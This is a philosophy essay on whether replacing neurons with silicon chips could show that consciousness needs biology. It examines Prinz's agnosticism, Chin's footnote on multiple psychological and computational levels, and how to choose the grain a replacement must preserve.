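# Chip replacement and levels of description: what replacing neurons can show about whether consciousness needs biology

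## The chip-replacement test and the ideas behind it

Chip replacement is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace each neuron in a living person's brain with a silicon chip that does the same work, so the person goes on perceiving, remembering and deciding as before. Philosophers use it to ask whether consciousness needs biology, or whether the right organisation would produce it in any material. David Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons one at a time and argues that experience would survive. Jesse Prinz argues in *Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience* (2003) that even after a perfect operation, nobody could find out whether the patient still had experiences.

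Both arguments assume that the surgeons can change the biology of the brain and leave everything above it alone. Prinz knew that this was a simplification, and Chuanfei Chin, who takes up Prinz's argument in *Artificial Consciousness* (2018), admits the difficulty in a footnote. There is more than one level above the biology, and real chips would probably preserve some of what is there and lose the rest. How much this weakens the test depends on what a level is and on what philosophers assume about how levels are related.

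### Levels and realisers

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Chin uses Ned Block's 1995 definition, in which the phenomenal properties of a state together make up what it is like to be in that state. Pains, feelings and perceptions are the standard examples. A smoke alarm detects smoke but presumably has no subjective experience.

A level of description is a way of describing a system that keeps some distinctions and leaves out others. At one level, for example, a mousetrap is a device for catching mice. At a finer level, it is a bar under tension, a catch, and a plate that releases the catch when a mouse steps on it. At a still finer level, it is a certain amount of steel and pine. All three descriptions are true of the same object, but they differ in grain, the amount of detail they keep. The first fits both spring traps and glue traps, while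 the second excludes glue traps but doesn't specify whether the spring is steel or brass.

The spring and bar are this trap's realiser, meaning the lower-level parts and processes that carry out the higher-level job. In another trap the realiser is glue. Something is multiply realisable when different lower-level arrangements can carry it out, as with mousetraps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Block and Jerry Fodor used mousetraps in 1972 as an everyday example of multiple realisability, which they believed was also true of minds.

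Supervenience means that the higher level cannot change unless the lower level does. A set trap, for example, cannot become a sprung trap while every part of it stays exactly as it was. But the lower level can change without changing the higher one. If the trap's spring is replaced with a brass spring of the same strength, the trap can still be set as before. So if experience supervenes on the brain, every difference in experience involves some physical difference, but it doesn't follow which physical differences have no effect on experience. People who accept supervenience can therefore still disagree about whether replacing neurons with silicon chips would change experience.

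Participants in the debate describe a person in three ways. Psychological descriptions cover perceiving, attending, remembering and deciding. Computational descriptions cover information processing, meaning representations and the steps that transform them. Biological descriptions cover cells, membranes, chemistry and metabolism. The usual picture stacks these levels with psychology at the top and biology at the bottom, so that the biology realises the computation and the computation realises the psychology.

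### Putnam, Fodor and the case against brain states

Multiple realisability entered the philosophy of mind as an objection to identity theory. Early identity theorists held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state, which neuroscience would discover. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, although their nervous systems differ a great deal. The identity theorist therefore has to find one kind of physical-chemical state that occurs in all these animals when, and only when, they are in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly hopeless. Because the theory covered every kind of mental state, a single kind with no matching physical state would be enough to refute it. And since its defenders said that the identities held by natural law, the theory also had to cover creatures that are merely possible, such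 as androids with silicon parts.

Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in 1974. He accepted that each particular pain is identical to some physical event, but denied that pain as a general kind is identical to any physical kind. A law connecting pain to physics would have to match it with a long list of alternatives: one state in humans, or another in octopuses, or some other in whatever else can suffer. Fodor thought it overwhelmingly likely that no physical science would have laws about such a list.

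If no physical kind makes a state a pain, something else must. Functionalists say that it is the state's causes and effects: tissue damage causes it, and it causes the belief that one is hurt, the wish for relief, and crying out. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argued that if pain is a functional state, it cannot be a brain state, because creatures without brains could realise the same Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows fixed rules to change state and to read and write symbols on a tape. Block also criticised functionalism in the essay. He imagined a billion people in China duplicating the organisation of a human mind by radio, and doubted that the system they formed would feel anything.

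David Lewis had already proposed a way for identity theorists to accept Putnam's examples. There can be only one winning lottery number even though it was 61 last week and 03 this week, because "only one" means one per week. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. This reply is good, and it leaves room for a theory on which human consciousness has a definite neural basis while consciousness elsewhere has some other basis or does not occur.

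The case for multiple realisability is fairly strong for memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* counts memory as probably multiply realisable, and water as not. An experimenter can establish that an octopus remembers by watching what it does. The case is harder to make for experience, because Putnam's argument starts from the premise that other creatures, including androids, could be in pain. Someone who believes that feeling requires living cells will accept that an android could have a state with all the causes and effects of pain, but will deny that the state hurts. Concluding that it hurts requires a stronger claim, substrate independence, which is the view that the right organisation is enough for a mental state in any material that can support that organisation. Multiple realisability alone does not establish this, since a state could have many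 different realisers that are all alive.

Putnam himself later raised a different problem for functionalism. By 1988 he was arguing that minds are "computationally" as well as "compositionally" plastic, so that two systems could share a mental state and yet be in different computational states. If he was right, different computations can underlie the same psychology, just as different materials can carry out the same computation. A duplicate could then match a person psychologically but not computationally.

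### Prinz's theory of human consciousness

Prinz already had a theory of how consciousness works in humans when he considered whether silicon could support it. In *A Neurofunctional Theory of Consciousness*, Prinz (2005) divided the subject into three problems: what we are conscious of, where in the brain consciousness arises, and how certain states come to be conscious. Chin sets out Prinz's answers level by level.

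In psychological terms, this account holds that consciousness in humans arises when we attend to our perceptions in a way that makes them available for deliberation and deliberate action. We perceive the world through our senses and from a vantage point; in Prinz's phrase, there is no conscious experience "of a view from nowhere". A driver who notices a cyclist, for example, can choose to brake, steer round or wave, whereas a knee-jerk reflex involves no such choice.

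The computational version starts from the fact that perception works in stages. Low-level representations, such as those of separate edges and patches of colour, are too local to form a coherent whole. High-level representations are too abstract to preserve a perspective, since the category "chair" is the same from every side. Prinz places the contents of consciousness at the intermediate stage, where the system represents a coherent object from the viewer's perspective. Attention is a process that filters representations and passes some of them on to working memory, a short-term store with some executive abilities that handles deliberate control.

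Prinz assigns this processing to a brain circuit that links the temporal cortex, for perception, the parietal cortex, for attention, and the frontal cortex, for working memory. By 2012 he had made the neural part more specific. He proposed that an intermediate-level representation is realised by a pattern of activity in neurons, which he calls a vectorwave. The representation becomes conscious when and only when this pattern fires in the gamma range, a band of fast rhythms, and so becomes available to working memory. The theory ties a functional description to a particular sort of neural event, so the word "neurofunctional" in the title of his 2005 essay fits it well.

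Part of the evidence comes from experiments on inattentional blindness. People absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit, and afterwards deny having seen it. Prinz accepts their denials and concludes that there is no experience without attention. Others interpret the same results differently, including Block, who holds that people experience more than they can attend to or report. The chip argument does not depend on who is right. Chin points out that the limit Prinz found applies whichever empirical theory is correct. Any successful theory of human consciousness will describe psychology, information processing and neural activity that occur together, and one can still ask which of them consciousness consists in.

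### The difference-maker test

In a healthy human all these things come as a package. Observation of healthy humans therefore cannot show whether the living neurons are part of what consciousness is, or merely the equipment that humans happen to run it on. Prinz's way of separating the two is to look for what he calls "difference-makers". The procedure has the shape of any controlled experiment:

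1. Take subjects whom everyone accepts as conscious, such as ordinary adult humans.
2. Choose the level to test.
3. Change the processes at that level and keep the processes at every other level as they were.
4. See whether consciousness changes. If it does, that is evidence that something at the tested level is constitutive of consciousness, meaning that it is part of what consciousness is. If it does not, the old processes were one realiser among others.

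The argument depends mostly on the third step. A heavy blow to the head changes much of the brain's biology and often abolishes consciousness, but it also abolishes attention and working memory, so we can't tell which loss mattered. We can attribute the result to one level only if the change was confined to that level. Such a change is easy to make in a mousetrap. If we replace the steel spring with a brass one of equal strength and the trap still catches mice, we can conclude that steel was never essential.

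Chin's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (2015), illustrates the test with working memory, which Prinz describes at three levels adapted from David Marr's model of vision. At the psychological level, working memory is a temporary store with some executive capacities. At the level of information processing, which the thesis calls the algorithmic level, it is a set of rules, representations and operations. At the biological level, it is a series of physical events in the nervous system. To test the biology, the experimenter has to replace those physical events without changing the other two levels.

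Prinz supposes that it is technically possible for surgeons to replace neurons with silicon chips, and that the laws of nature allow this while the relevant psychological and computational processes stay constant. If both suppositions hold, the patient becomes what he calls a functional duplicate of a normal person with a normal brain. The duplicate behaves exactly as the original did. It complains of pain, shows signs of anger, and talks about sunsets and the smell of roses as anyone would.

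The experiment then fails at its fourth step, because the available measures of experience are behavioural and the operation guarantees in advance that behaviour will stay the same. Prinz concludes that we must stay agnostic about experience in machines, even if the science of human consciousness succeeds by its own standards. He claims that we cannot know whether silicon minds are possible, not that they are impossible, and he does not object to materialism.

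### Two litres and a teaspoon

Someone who is agnostic in this way can still know a lot about consciousness, and Prinz specifies how much. A property is necessary for consciousness if nothing is conscious without it, and sufficient if everything that has it is conscious. One can know some properties of each kind without knowing any that is both.

He illustrates this with alcohol. Two litres are sufficient to make a person drunk, and at least a teaspoon is necessary. Someone can be sure of both facts and still have no idea what quantity is both necessary and sufficient.

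Humans have attended perception from a point of view, intermediate-level representations that reach working memory, and living neurons that carry all this out. Together these are sufficient for consciousness, since we have them and are conscious. Computers lack the full set. A computer could have the psychological and computational organisation, which Prinz's theory treats as necessary, but not the living neurons. Prinz says engineers could give a machine every property we know to be necessary and still not know whether they had created experience. The minimum sufficient for consciousness lies somewhere between the organisation alone and the complete living brain.

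The comparison with alcohol also shows why the problem is unusual. An experimenter could give intermediate doses of alcohol and watch for slurred speech. Chip replacement is an attempt at an intermediate dose, since it keeps all of the organisation and none of the cells, but the subject would behave the same way whether or not their consciousness had changed.

Prinz calls himself a mysterian on these grounds, meaning he thinks part of the nature of consciousness will stay permanently out of reach. He adds that he is not a defeatist mysterian. He believes we are very close to understanding the material basis of consciousness but will never understand it completely.

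Chin thinks this combination is less stable than it looks. Prinz is confident that attention is necessary, partly because he feels little temptation to credit clams, insects or single-celled paramecia with experience. But scientists still disagree about whether hermit crabs and human foetuses, whose perceptual systems are also limited, have experiences. Subjects can also report only what they attend to, so their reports cannot show whether attention is needed for experience or only for reporting it. If the limits of reporting oblige Prinz to be agnostic about biology, they seem to oblige him to be agnostic about attention too. This argument seems right, and it leaves some doubt about whether even the teaspoon lacks experience. But it does not rescue the chip test, because the duplicate has full attention and working memory.

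McClelland (2024) still defends the agnostic position in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*. He argues that a verdict should rest on solid scientific evidence, and that both the biological and the functional camps overestimate what the evidence shows. Chin thinks Prinz understated the problem, because inference to the best explanation is no better than behaviour for deciding between the rival structures.

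### The footnote

All of this assumes that the duplicate could exist. Godfrey-Smith (2023) remarks that philosophers have become used to talking as if a person's brain could have a perfect functional duplicate, and he credits Rosa Cao with first pushing him to doubt that the biological details are irrelevant. He questions whether another material could do everything that neurons do. Chin's footnote raises a different worry, which applies even if silicon can do all of it.

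The thought experiment supposes that the surgeons keep the psychological and computational processes constant. In a footnote, Chin calls this "a common idealisation". In reality, he writes, "we will find more than one psychological level and more than one computational one", and during a replacement we would be "more likely to keep constant processes at less fine-grained psychological and computational levels". He adds that testing for consciousness remains difficult and becomes more complicated.

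He rightly cites Prinz for the point. According to Chin's thesis, Prinz had stressed that each of his three levels has multiple tiers, with "scores of levels to choose from", and that there is no reason to expect the levels of an organic and an inorganic device to converge perfectly. Both men then set the matter aside to concentrate on the problem of principle. The simplification is a fair way to isolate that problem, because Prinz would still have no test even if a duplicate matched a person at every level above the biology.

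It is much more questionable as a description of an experiment. Suppose the chips give the patient a working memory that stores and manipulates information well enough for every ordinary purpose. On a coarse description, nothing has changed. A finer description might include how many items the memory holds, how quickly they fade, and which ones it loses first when it is full, and on that description the patient may have changed a good deal. Prinz discussed a similar case, in which creatures share our psychological profile but differ subtly in their algorithms, with working memories of a different capacity or different executive functions. He thought a similar problem of knowledge arises for these creatures, but he treated them as a separate case from the functional duplicate. If Chin's footnote is correct, a real operation would probably turn the patient into one of them.

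The difference-maker test depends on changing the biology and nothing else. An actual chip replacement would probably also change any finer psychological or computational organisation that the chips failed to carry over, so it would not meet this condition. We therefore need to know which levels a replacement would have to preserve before its result could count for or against biology.

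## Listing the levels: why a brain has several psychological and several computational ones

Prinz's three levels go back to David Marr, who wrote in *Vision* (1982) that one must understand any information-processing machine at three levels. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock 1991) explains the scheme with Marr's example of a cash register. The top level is what the register does and why. It adds, so the theory required is the theory of addition. The middle level is the representations and the algorithm, meaning the symbols the register uses and the procedure it follows. It might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a column comes to more than nine. The bottom level is the hardware. The digits might be positions on a ten-notch metal wheel or electrical states in a circuit.

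The description at each level doesn't determine the one at the level below. A cash register could add in binary instead of decimal, and a child doing sums on paper may follow the same procedure as the register without any wheels or circuits.

Marr called the top level the level of computational theory, which is confusing because Prinz and Chin use "computational" for representations and the steps that transform them, which Marr called the level of representation and algorithm. Marr's computational level is closer to what they call psychological. In *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, Johnson (2009) places the capacities that cognitive psychologists describe at Marr's top level and quotes a suggestion by Bechtel, Abrahamsen and Graham that "task analysis" would be a better name for that level.

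Preserving the computational level requires much more of the chips in Prinz's sense of the term than in Marr's. In Marr's sense, the patient only has to perform the same tasks as before, just as a clockwork cash register and a pocket calculator can both add despite their different mechanisms. In Prinz's sense, the chips must also use the same representations and take them through the same steps.

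### Marr's questions at many levels

McClamrock argues that Marr's levels are three kinds of question that we can ask at each of many levels of organisation. If Marr's list were instead a complete list of levels, a brain would have only one task description, one algorithm and one kind of hardware, and Chin's footnote would be wrong.

Computers show why there can be several computational levels. Suppose a computer is doing a firm's accounts with a program in Lisp, a programming language built around lists. One Lisp instruction fetches the first item on a list, but the program doesn't specify how the machine stores the list or finds the item. Another program, written in the machine's own code, specifies this using its own symbols and steps. So the Lisp program is carried out by more software, and the physical circuits are at a level below both programs.

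For each of these programs, one can ask what its structures and steps are, what they contribute to the larger system, and what carries out its basic steps. McClamrock says that only investigation can establish how many algorithmic levels a particular system has. The brain might have none, as believed by some philosophers who expect neuroscience to do away with mental representations. Or it might have many, like an ordinary computer. McClamrock rejects the view that cognitive systems lack nested levels of processing, and he sees no persuasive reason to treat the brain as an exception among complex systems.

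He also explains why Marr's three levels are easy to mistake for a complete list. Moving from Marr's top level to the middle one both adds detail and removes context, but the two changes can be made separately. In a carburettor, an air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a valve instead of a choke leaves out the context without describing any smaller parts. Similarly, a chip might match a neuron perfectly on the laboratory bench and still do a different job in the brain if its connections there differ from the neuron's.

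A dispute from 1985 shows how the idea of a single algorithmic level can cause confusion. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed models of cognition made of simple connected units. Donald Broadbent replied that the standard explanations in cognitive psychology were the algorithmic ones, and that the networks described only their implementation. McClelland and Rumelhart insisted that their work was at the algorithmic level. McClamrock thinks the dispute was pointless, because a network might carry out the steps that are basic in a higher-level algorithm. Both descriptions would then be computational, and a chip could preserve the higher-level algorithm while replacing the network with something else.

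### Capacities made of simpler capacities

The list can gain psychological levels in the same way. William Lycan argued in 1987 that a mental capacity consists of simpler capacities, which themselves consist of still simpler ones. Johnson recounts Lycan's example, a face recogniser with invented details. A viewpoint locator detects whether the face is seen from the front or in profile. An analyser codes its features, and a "librarian" compares the code with those in memory. If the librarian finds a match, a "public relations officer" prompts the speech system to say the name.

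The analyser might itself consist of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that records each square as dark or light. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains photosensitive chemicals. On this view, "function" and "structure" are relative terms. The scanner is part of the analyser's structure, but it also has its own function, which some further structure carries out.

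The same goes for "realiser", so an instruction to replace the realiser and keep the function is incomplete. A surgeon could remove the grid and scanner and install a device that measures the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. Another could keep both and replace only the photosensitive chemicals. Both patients might still recognise the same faces, but only the patient with the new chemicals would do so in the old way.

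Johnson objects that Lycan has put two kinds of thing into one hierarchy. Atoms, molecules and cells are different physical things, and the larger ones consist of the smaller ones. But a segment of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are the same physical thing under different descriptions. Johnson thinks psychological capacities are likewise the activity of neurons under another description. Anatomists have identified an organ that pumps blood, but nobody has found a physical face recogniser in the brain that is anything more than a collection of neurons. Dividing a capacity into smaller capacities is also not enough to get us to the neurons, because at some point we have to identify the cells that carry them out.

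He proposes two separate scales instead. One orders things in nature, from atoms through molecules and cells to organisms. The other orders descriptions, as Marr's levels do. A psychological capacity is then a way of describing what cells, and to some extent molecules, are doing.

This is a good objection to Lycan's account of what capacities are, but it does not shorten the list of levels. "She recognises faces" and "she locates the viewpoint, codes the features and searches her memory" may describe the same neurons, but they are still different descriptions, and chips could make the first true of a patient without making the second true.

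### Descriptions, parts and stages

Johnson's distinction is one of several that the word "level" tends to hide. In *Levels* (2015), Craver recommends that whenever someone uses the word, we ask what they are ranking and what makes one item higher than another.

Levels of description rank different ways of describing the same whole. In Craver's understanding of Marr's levels, the hardware realises the algorithm, which in the right context realises the computation in Marr's sense. The algorithm is not located inside the computation and does not cause it.

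Levels of composition rank wholes above their parts. Craver's example is learning to run through a maze. One component of the mechanism is the hippocampus, a brain region thought to form a map of the maze. Changes in the connections between its cells help explain how it acquires the map, and certain receptors in those connections contribute to the changes. A receptor is part of this mechanism, but it does not learn the maze. These levels are also local. One cannot rank the hippocampus above or below some part of the kidney, because neither is part of the other.

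The two kinds of level differ in how a change at one level depends on changes at another. An animal's memory of the maze can change while one particular receptor stays the same, since the difference may lie elsewhere in the brain, but it cannot change while everything that realises it stays the same. Chip replacement involves both kinds of level, because the surgeon replaces parts, one neuron at a time, while the philosophical question is about the whole patient under some description.

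Scientists also use "level" for stages of processing. Visual information passes from the retina to a relay station in the thalamus and then to the visual cortex, and the early stages are called low-level and the later ones high-level. This ranking follows the flow of information, and earlier stages affect later ones. Levels of realisation are different because, as Craver points out, they are not earlier or later than one another.

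Prinz's "intermediate level" is a stage of processing that falls between separate edges and abstract categories. *The Conscious Brain*, a review of Prinz's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives a parallel case from language. Cognitive scientists believe that listeners represent many things, from tiny differences in the timing of a speaker's voice to the role of a remark in a conversation. Listeners seem to experience something in between, namely whole sentences with properties that are not too abstract.

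Prinz's theory requires the intermediate stage of perception to keep working. We can describe that stage psychologically, computationally or biologically, in any amount of detail, so the fact that it is intermediate doesn't imply that chips need to preserve only a middling amount of detail. We still have to ask how closely the chips must match what neurons do at that stage.

### Remembering a telephone number

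Suppose a woman hears a seven-digit telephone number, keeps it in mind for ten seconds and says it aloud. The second of these three stages alone can be described in at least seven ways, each of which can include a distinction that the coarser descriptions leave out.

The coarsest level describes what the person can do. She can remember the number long enough to say it. This distinguishes her from someone who forgets it but does not specify how she remembers.

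A description in terms of storage and rehearsal partly specifies how she remembers the number. It fades from a short-term store within seconds unless she refreshes it by silently repeating it. A man who pictures the digits on a page might remember the number equally well. If both had to keep saying "the, the, the" while they remembered it, she would probably do worse, and he might not. They have the same ability but exercise it differently. The description of the ability and the description of how each person exercises it are both psychological, so there are already two psychological levels.

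An algorithm would specify how she keeps the digits in order. She might link each digit to the next, in which case losing the fourth may make it hard to recall the rest. Or she might tag each digit with its position, in which case she may be more likely to swap two neighbours. Either procedure counts as storage plus rehearsal, and a tester who recorded only whether she got the number right could miss the difference.

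The same algorithm could run in different networks of neurons. In one network, a group of cells might hold a digit by exciting one another, so that they keep firing until she speaks. In another, the connections within the group might strengthen for a few seconds, so that the cells could fall almost silent and become active again when she needs the digit. A brief interruption of all firing would probably erase the digit in the first network, but it might survive in the second.

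A network description may include only the average activity of each group of neurons. A description of single neurons adds which cells produce spikes (the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal) and exactly when. Two groups could have the same average firing rate even if the cells in one fired together in a rhythm and the cells in the other fired at random. This difference is very important in Prinz's theory, according to which a representation is conscious only when its pattern fires in the gamma range. Chips that matched only the average rates might preserve the woman's memory of the number but lose the rhythm.

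Even a complete record of her spikes would not show how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. Neurons receive many of their inputs through dendrites, branching fibres that can combine signals before they reach the cell body. Two signals that arrive together on one branch may have a stronger effect than the same signals on separate branches. So two cells could fire identically while she remembers this number but differently while she remembers another, because the second number sends signals to different branches.

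Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. In *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing*, Bechtel (2022) describes a network of about 27 neurons that controls the muscles a lobster uses to grind its food. The physical connections are fixed, but adding dopamine or other chemicals changes how the network behaves, and individual neurons respond to dopamine in different ways. If the woman's memory circuits work similarly, a sudden fright might affect how well she keeps the number in mind without changing the wiring. We could not explain that effect from a wiring diagram, however detailed.

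The descriptions form a series because each one adds a distinction, not because each covers smaller parts than the one before. Dendrites are parts of neurons, and neurons are parts of networks, but the neuromodulator in this last description spreads through a region of the brain and is not part of a dendrite. Moving back through the series means grouping detailed states that count as the same for some purpose, which is called coarse-graining.

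### Is chemistry part of the computation?

The woman's ability and her use of rehearsal clearly belong to psychology, and the algorithm to computation. The rest is harder to classify, because networks and spikes carry information but also consist of living cells and their activity. One could draw the border just below the spikes, so that electrical signals count as computation and the chemistry that keeps them going counts as biology.

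Bechtel rejects this division. He traces it to a long dispute about whether neurons communicate electrically or chemically. In the early 1950s, John Eccles, a leading defender of the electrical view, found evidence about inhibition that he could not explain electrically. Most researchers then came to accept chemical transmission, but many of them still thought of neurons as switches, with the chemistry only passing a signal across the gap between two cells.

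Bechtel accepts that this is roughly right for some signals. When glutamate, a common transmitter, acts on receptors that control ion channels, it produces an electrical current in the receiving cell. But mammalian brains use more than twenty small-molecule transmitters and over a hundred peptides (short chains of amino acids). Having so many would be puzzling if they all did the same switching job.

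Bechtel's examples include the neurons that release orexin, a peptide that promotes eating and wakefulness. These neurons receive chemical signals of hunger and fullness, which other neurons produce in response to hormones from the gut and fat. The orexin neurons combine these with signals about arousal and adjust how much orexin they make. Bechtel describes this as assessing the body's nutritional state and deciding whether to start feeding. This works quite differently from a switch, because peptides can spread through the space between cells to any cell with the right receptor, where they can start chains of reactions that change which genes the cell expresses.

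He concludes that explanations of how the brain processes information should go down as far as these reactions but no further, because the quantum physics of the reactions would tell us nothing more about the different ways in which the brain processes information. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, however, researchers choose a stopping point largely on pragmatic grounds, by going down to a level they consider well enough understood. This doesn't count against Bechtel's examples, because dopamine changes what a circuit does wherever researchers choose to stop explaining.

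The disagreement affects the third step of Prinz's test, in which the experimenter changes the biology and keeps the computation the same. Suppose engineers count dopamine as biology and build chips that reproduce only the electrical switching. If Bechtel is right, they have changed the patient's information processing too. If they instead count dopamine's effects as computation, the chips have to reproduce those effects, and the experiment has less biology left to test.

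Bechtel's examples still leave room for a distinction between computation and biology. Dopamine makes certain neurons in the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, more responsive to sustained input and less responsive to brief input. We can describe that role without mentioning dopamine, so the role would belong to a fine computational level and the molecule to biology. Whether anything other than dopamine could fill the whole role is a further question. But the border between the levels is lower than the comparison with switches suggests, and an experimenter has to say where it is before claiming to have changed only the biology.

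### Doubts about levels

Some philosophers doubt that neuroscience needs levels. In *No Levels, No Problems* (2013), Markus Eronen argued that Craver and Bechtel had no plausible criterion for when two things are at the same level. He recommended relying on composition and scale instead, which have clearer definitions. In *Levels of Organization* (2015), he defended what he called a deflationary account, again arguing against levels of mechanism.

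Craver concedes much of this. On his account, two components of a mechanism are at the same level only in the weak sense that neither is part of the other. If a mechanism contains two synapses, and the first contains a receptor, then the second synapse is, oddly, at the same level as both the first synapse and the receptor, even though the receptor is a level below the first synapse. Craver replies that being at the same level has no significance on his account, and that what matters is which things are parts of which.

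The chip test does not need levels of this kind. An experimenter could ask for chips that reproduce the timing of each neuron's spikes to within a few milliseconds, rather than chips that preserve the spiking level. The timing request is more useful to an engineer because it specifies the parts, the scale and the differences that matter.

A more troubling doubt concerns the psychological levels. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, argues that from the perspective of contemporary cognitive science there appears to be no personal level. If that is right, "she remembers the number" is a convenient summary of many processes, and there is no separate layer of personal facts for surgeons to preserve. "Storage plus rehearsal" might be such a summary too. A patient with chips could fit the summary as well as she did before, even if the underlying processes had changed. If consciousness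 depended on those processes, the experimenter would then have changed something important while believing the psychology had stayed constant.

A psychological description can be a convenient summary and still be accurate, so this is no reason to dismiss them all. McClamrock sensibly requires a description to be close enough to how the system behaves in its normal range of working conditions. An adding machine that makes mistakes only with enormous numbers is still an adder for most purposes, but one that makes mistakes with anything above seven probably isn't. By this standard, storage plus rehearsal belongs on the list if it correctly predicts what happens when the woman cannot repeat the number to herself, when she has to wait longer, and when the number has more digits. If it fails under such ordinary conditions, the experimenter should remove it from the list before anyone designs a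 chip to match it.

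## Choosing the grain that a replacement must preserve

Suppose surgeons are about to replace the neurons the woman uses to remember her telephone number. They could order chips that preserve only her ability to say the number after ten seconds, or chips that also preserve her silent rehearsal, the timing of each spike, or the way a sudden fright disturbs her memory. The more the chips must preserve, the less biology is left to test, but chips that preserve too little may change her information processing too. The experimenters have to decide before they build anything, so they need a way to specify exactly which differences a chip need not preserve.

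### Levels as groups of states

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats each level of description as a coarse-graining, which sorts a system's detailed states into groups and specifies only which group the current state is in. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, and a vast number of different molecular arrangements share the same values.

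Applied to Marr's levels, the idea needs two maps. A map here is a rule that assigns exactly one value to each item:

- g takes each physical state to the state of the algorithm it carries out.
- h takes each state of the algorithm to the input-output function that the algorithm computes, which is the computational level in Marr's sense.

Merge sort and bubble sort are two algorithms for putting a list of names in alphabetical order. Merge sort divides the names into small sorted piles and combines them, while bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. A laptop and a clerk with index cards can both use merge sort, and g maps their very different physical states to that same algorithm. Both algorithms produce the same sorted list from the same names, so h maps them to the same function. Applying g and then h maps the physical state to the function.

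Supervenience follows because each map gives only one value per item. If two physical states are identical, g cannot assign them different algorithms, so the algorithm can't change unless something physical does. Multiple realisability follows because the maps are many-to-one: different physical states share an algorithm, and different algorithms share a function. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that multiple realisability is part of what it means to describe a system at a coarser grain, rather than an additional claim about the world.

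A claim so easy to establish cannot show much, and they say they use the term in a modest sense that leaves open whether a mental state can occur in different materials. The grouping guarantees that many detailed states fit the coarse description, but not that any of them is a state of a silicon chip.

### Ten spikes in a tenth of a second

Divide a tenth of a second into 100 bins of one millisecond each, and suppose that a neuron can produce at most one spike per bin. In this period it produces ten. The number of ways to arrange ten spikes in 100 bins is

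100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 1.73 × 10¹³,

or about 17 trillion. A description by firing rate records only that the neuron fired at 100 spikes per second, and so treats all 17 trillion patterns as one. Real neurons need a short rest after each spike, which rules some patterns out, but even if the neuron could never fire in two neighbouring bins, more than six trillion would remain.

A chip that matches the neuron only on rate may produce any of the patterns. Whether this matters depends on the cell that receives them. Suppose neurons A and B both send signals to a third cell, which fires only when A and B spike in the same millisecond. At first A and B fire together all ten times, so the third cell fires ten times. Surgeons then replace A with a chip that produces ten spikes at random moments. Each spike has a one in ten chance of falling in the same millisecond as one of B's. The third cell will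 now fire once on average, and in about a third of cases it will not fire at all. An engineer who compared the firing rates of the chip and neuron A would find no difference, even though the third cell's average rate had fallen by nine tenths.

Now suppose that the third cell adds up the spikes that arrive over the whole period and responds to the total. It receives ten from A and ten from B whatever their timing, so it responds to the chip exactly as it responded to the neuron. The chip therefore doesn't need to reproduce the neuron's timing for this cell.

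More detail does not always help either. Suppose an improved chip produces the right number of spikes in each ten-millisecond stretch. If A fired once per stretch, only 10¹⁰ patterns now fit, about 1,700 times fewer than before. But each spike still has a one in ten chance of landing in the same millisecond as B's, so the coincidence-detecting cell still fires once on average. If chips instead replaced both A and B and delayed every spike by five milliseconds, every spike time would be wrong, but the third cell would still fire ten times, slightly late. The third cell depends on A and B firing together, and a description can capture this without giving the exact times. The experimenters therefore have to specify which differences a chip must preserve, as well as how much detail.

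### The critical level

The corresponding question about consciousness is which brain states can be grouped together because the differences between them don't affect experience. Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level as the coarsest level that still retains the structure relevant to consciousness. On any coarser description, two systems could look alike but differ in experience, while a finer description would add details that don't affect experience.

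Theories of consciousness disagree about which level is critical. Analytic behaviourists, who think being conscious consists in behaving in certain ways, place it at the input-output function. Computational functionalists place it at the algorithm, and biological naturalists such as John Searle place it in the living implementation. Searle objected to computational functionalism that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation preserves whatever depends only on the structure it copies, so the hurricane example does not settle whether consciousness is more like rain or addition. Likewise, replacement chips will preserve consciousness if they match the brain at the critical level or a finer one, but the surgeons do not know which level that is.

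The definition also needs a list of levels to choose from. If any grouping of states could count as a level, the critical level would be the one that grouped brain states by the experiences they produce. That would be true on every theory, but an engineer couldn't use it. Chandaria and colleagues therefore count a level only if some serious theory places consciousness there and the next coarser level cannot express the properties that matter in that theory. They have five levels because they divide Marr's implementation level into a system's own causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. They use these levels in a model for combining degrees of belief in the rival theories.

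They acknowledge that nothing in the mathematics favours five levels over ten or a hundred. The chip test needs more than five, because information processing, a single level on their list, could include both an algorithm for keeping digits in order and the average activity of a network, and a chip could preserve either without the other. Their scheme allows anyone with a reason to split a level to do so.

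They also warn that a single critical level is an idealisation. A theory may set several conditions for consciousness at different levels, or require a particular relation between levels. They then take the critical level to be the finest one that any part of the theory requires. In Prinz's account of human consciousness, for example, we can describe availability to working memory quite coarsely, but the gamma rhythm depends on when neurons fire, so the critical level must be fine enough to include the rhythm. This is a cautious rule for a surgeon to follow, but it may be far stricter than necessary. If the rhythm mattered only in the circuits for perception, chips elsewhere might need to match nothing finer than the firing rate.

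### Fine enough to fix behaviour

A surgeon who cannot identify the critical level might use behaviour as a guide. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, "at a fine enough grain", will have exactly the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation is defined by how many components it has, how many states each component can be in, and how the next states and outputs depend on the earlier states and inputs. It doesn't depend on what the components are made of.

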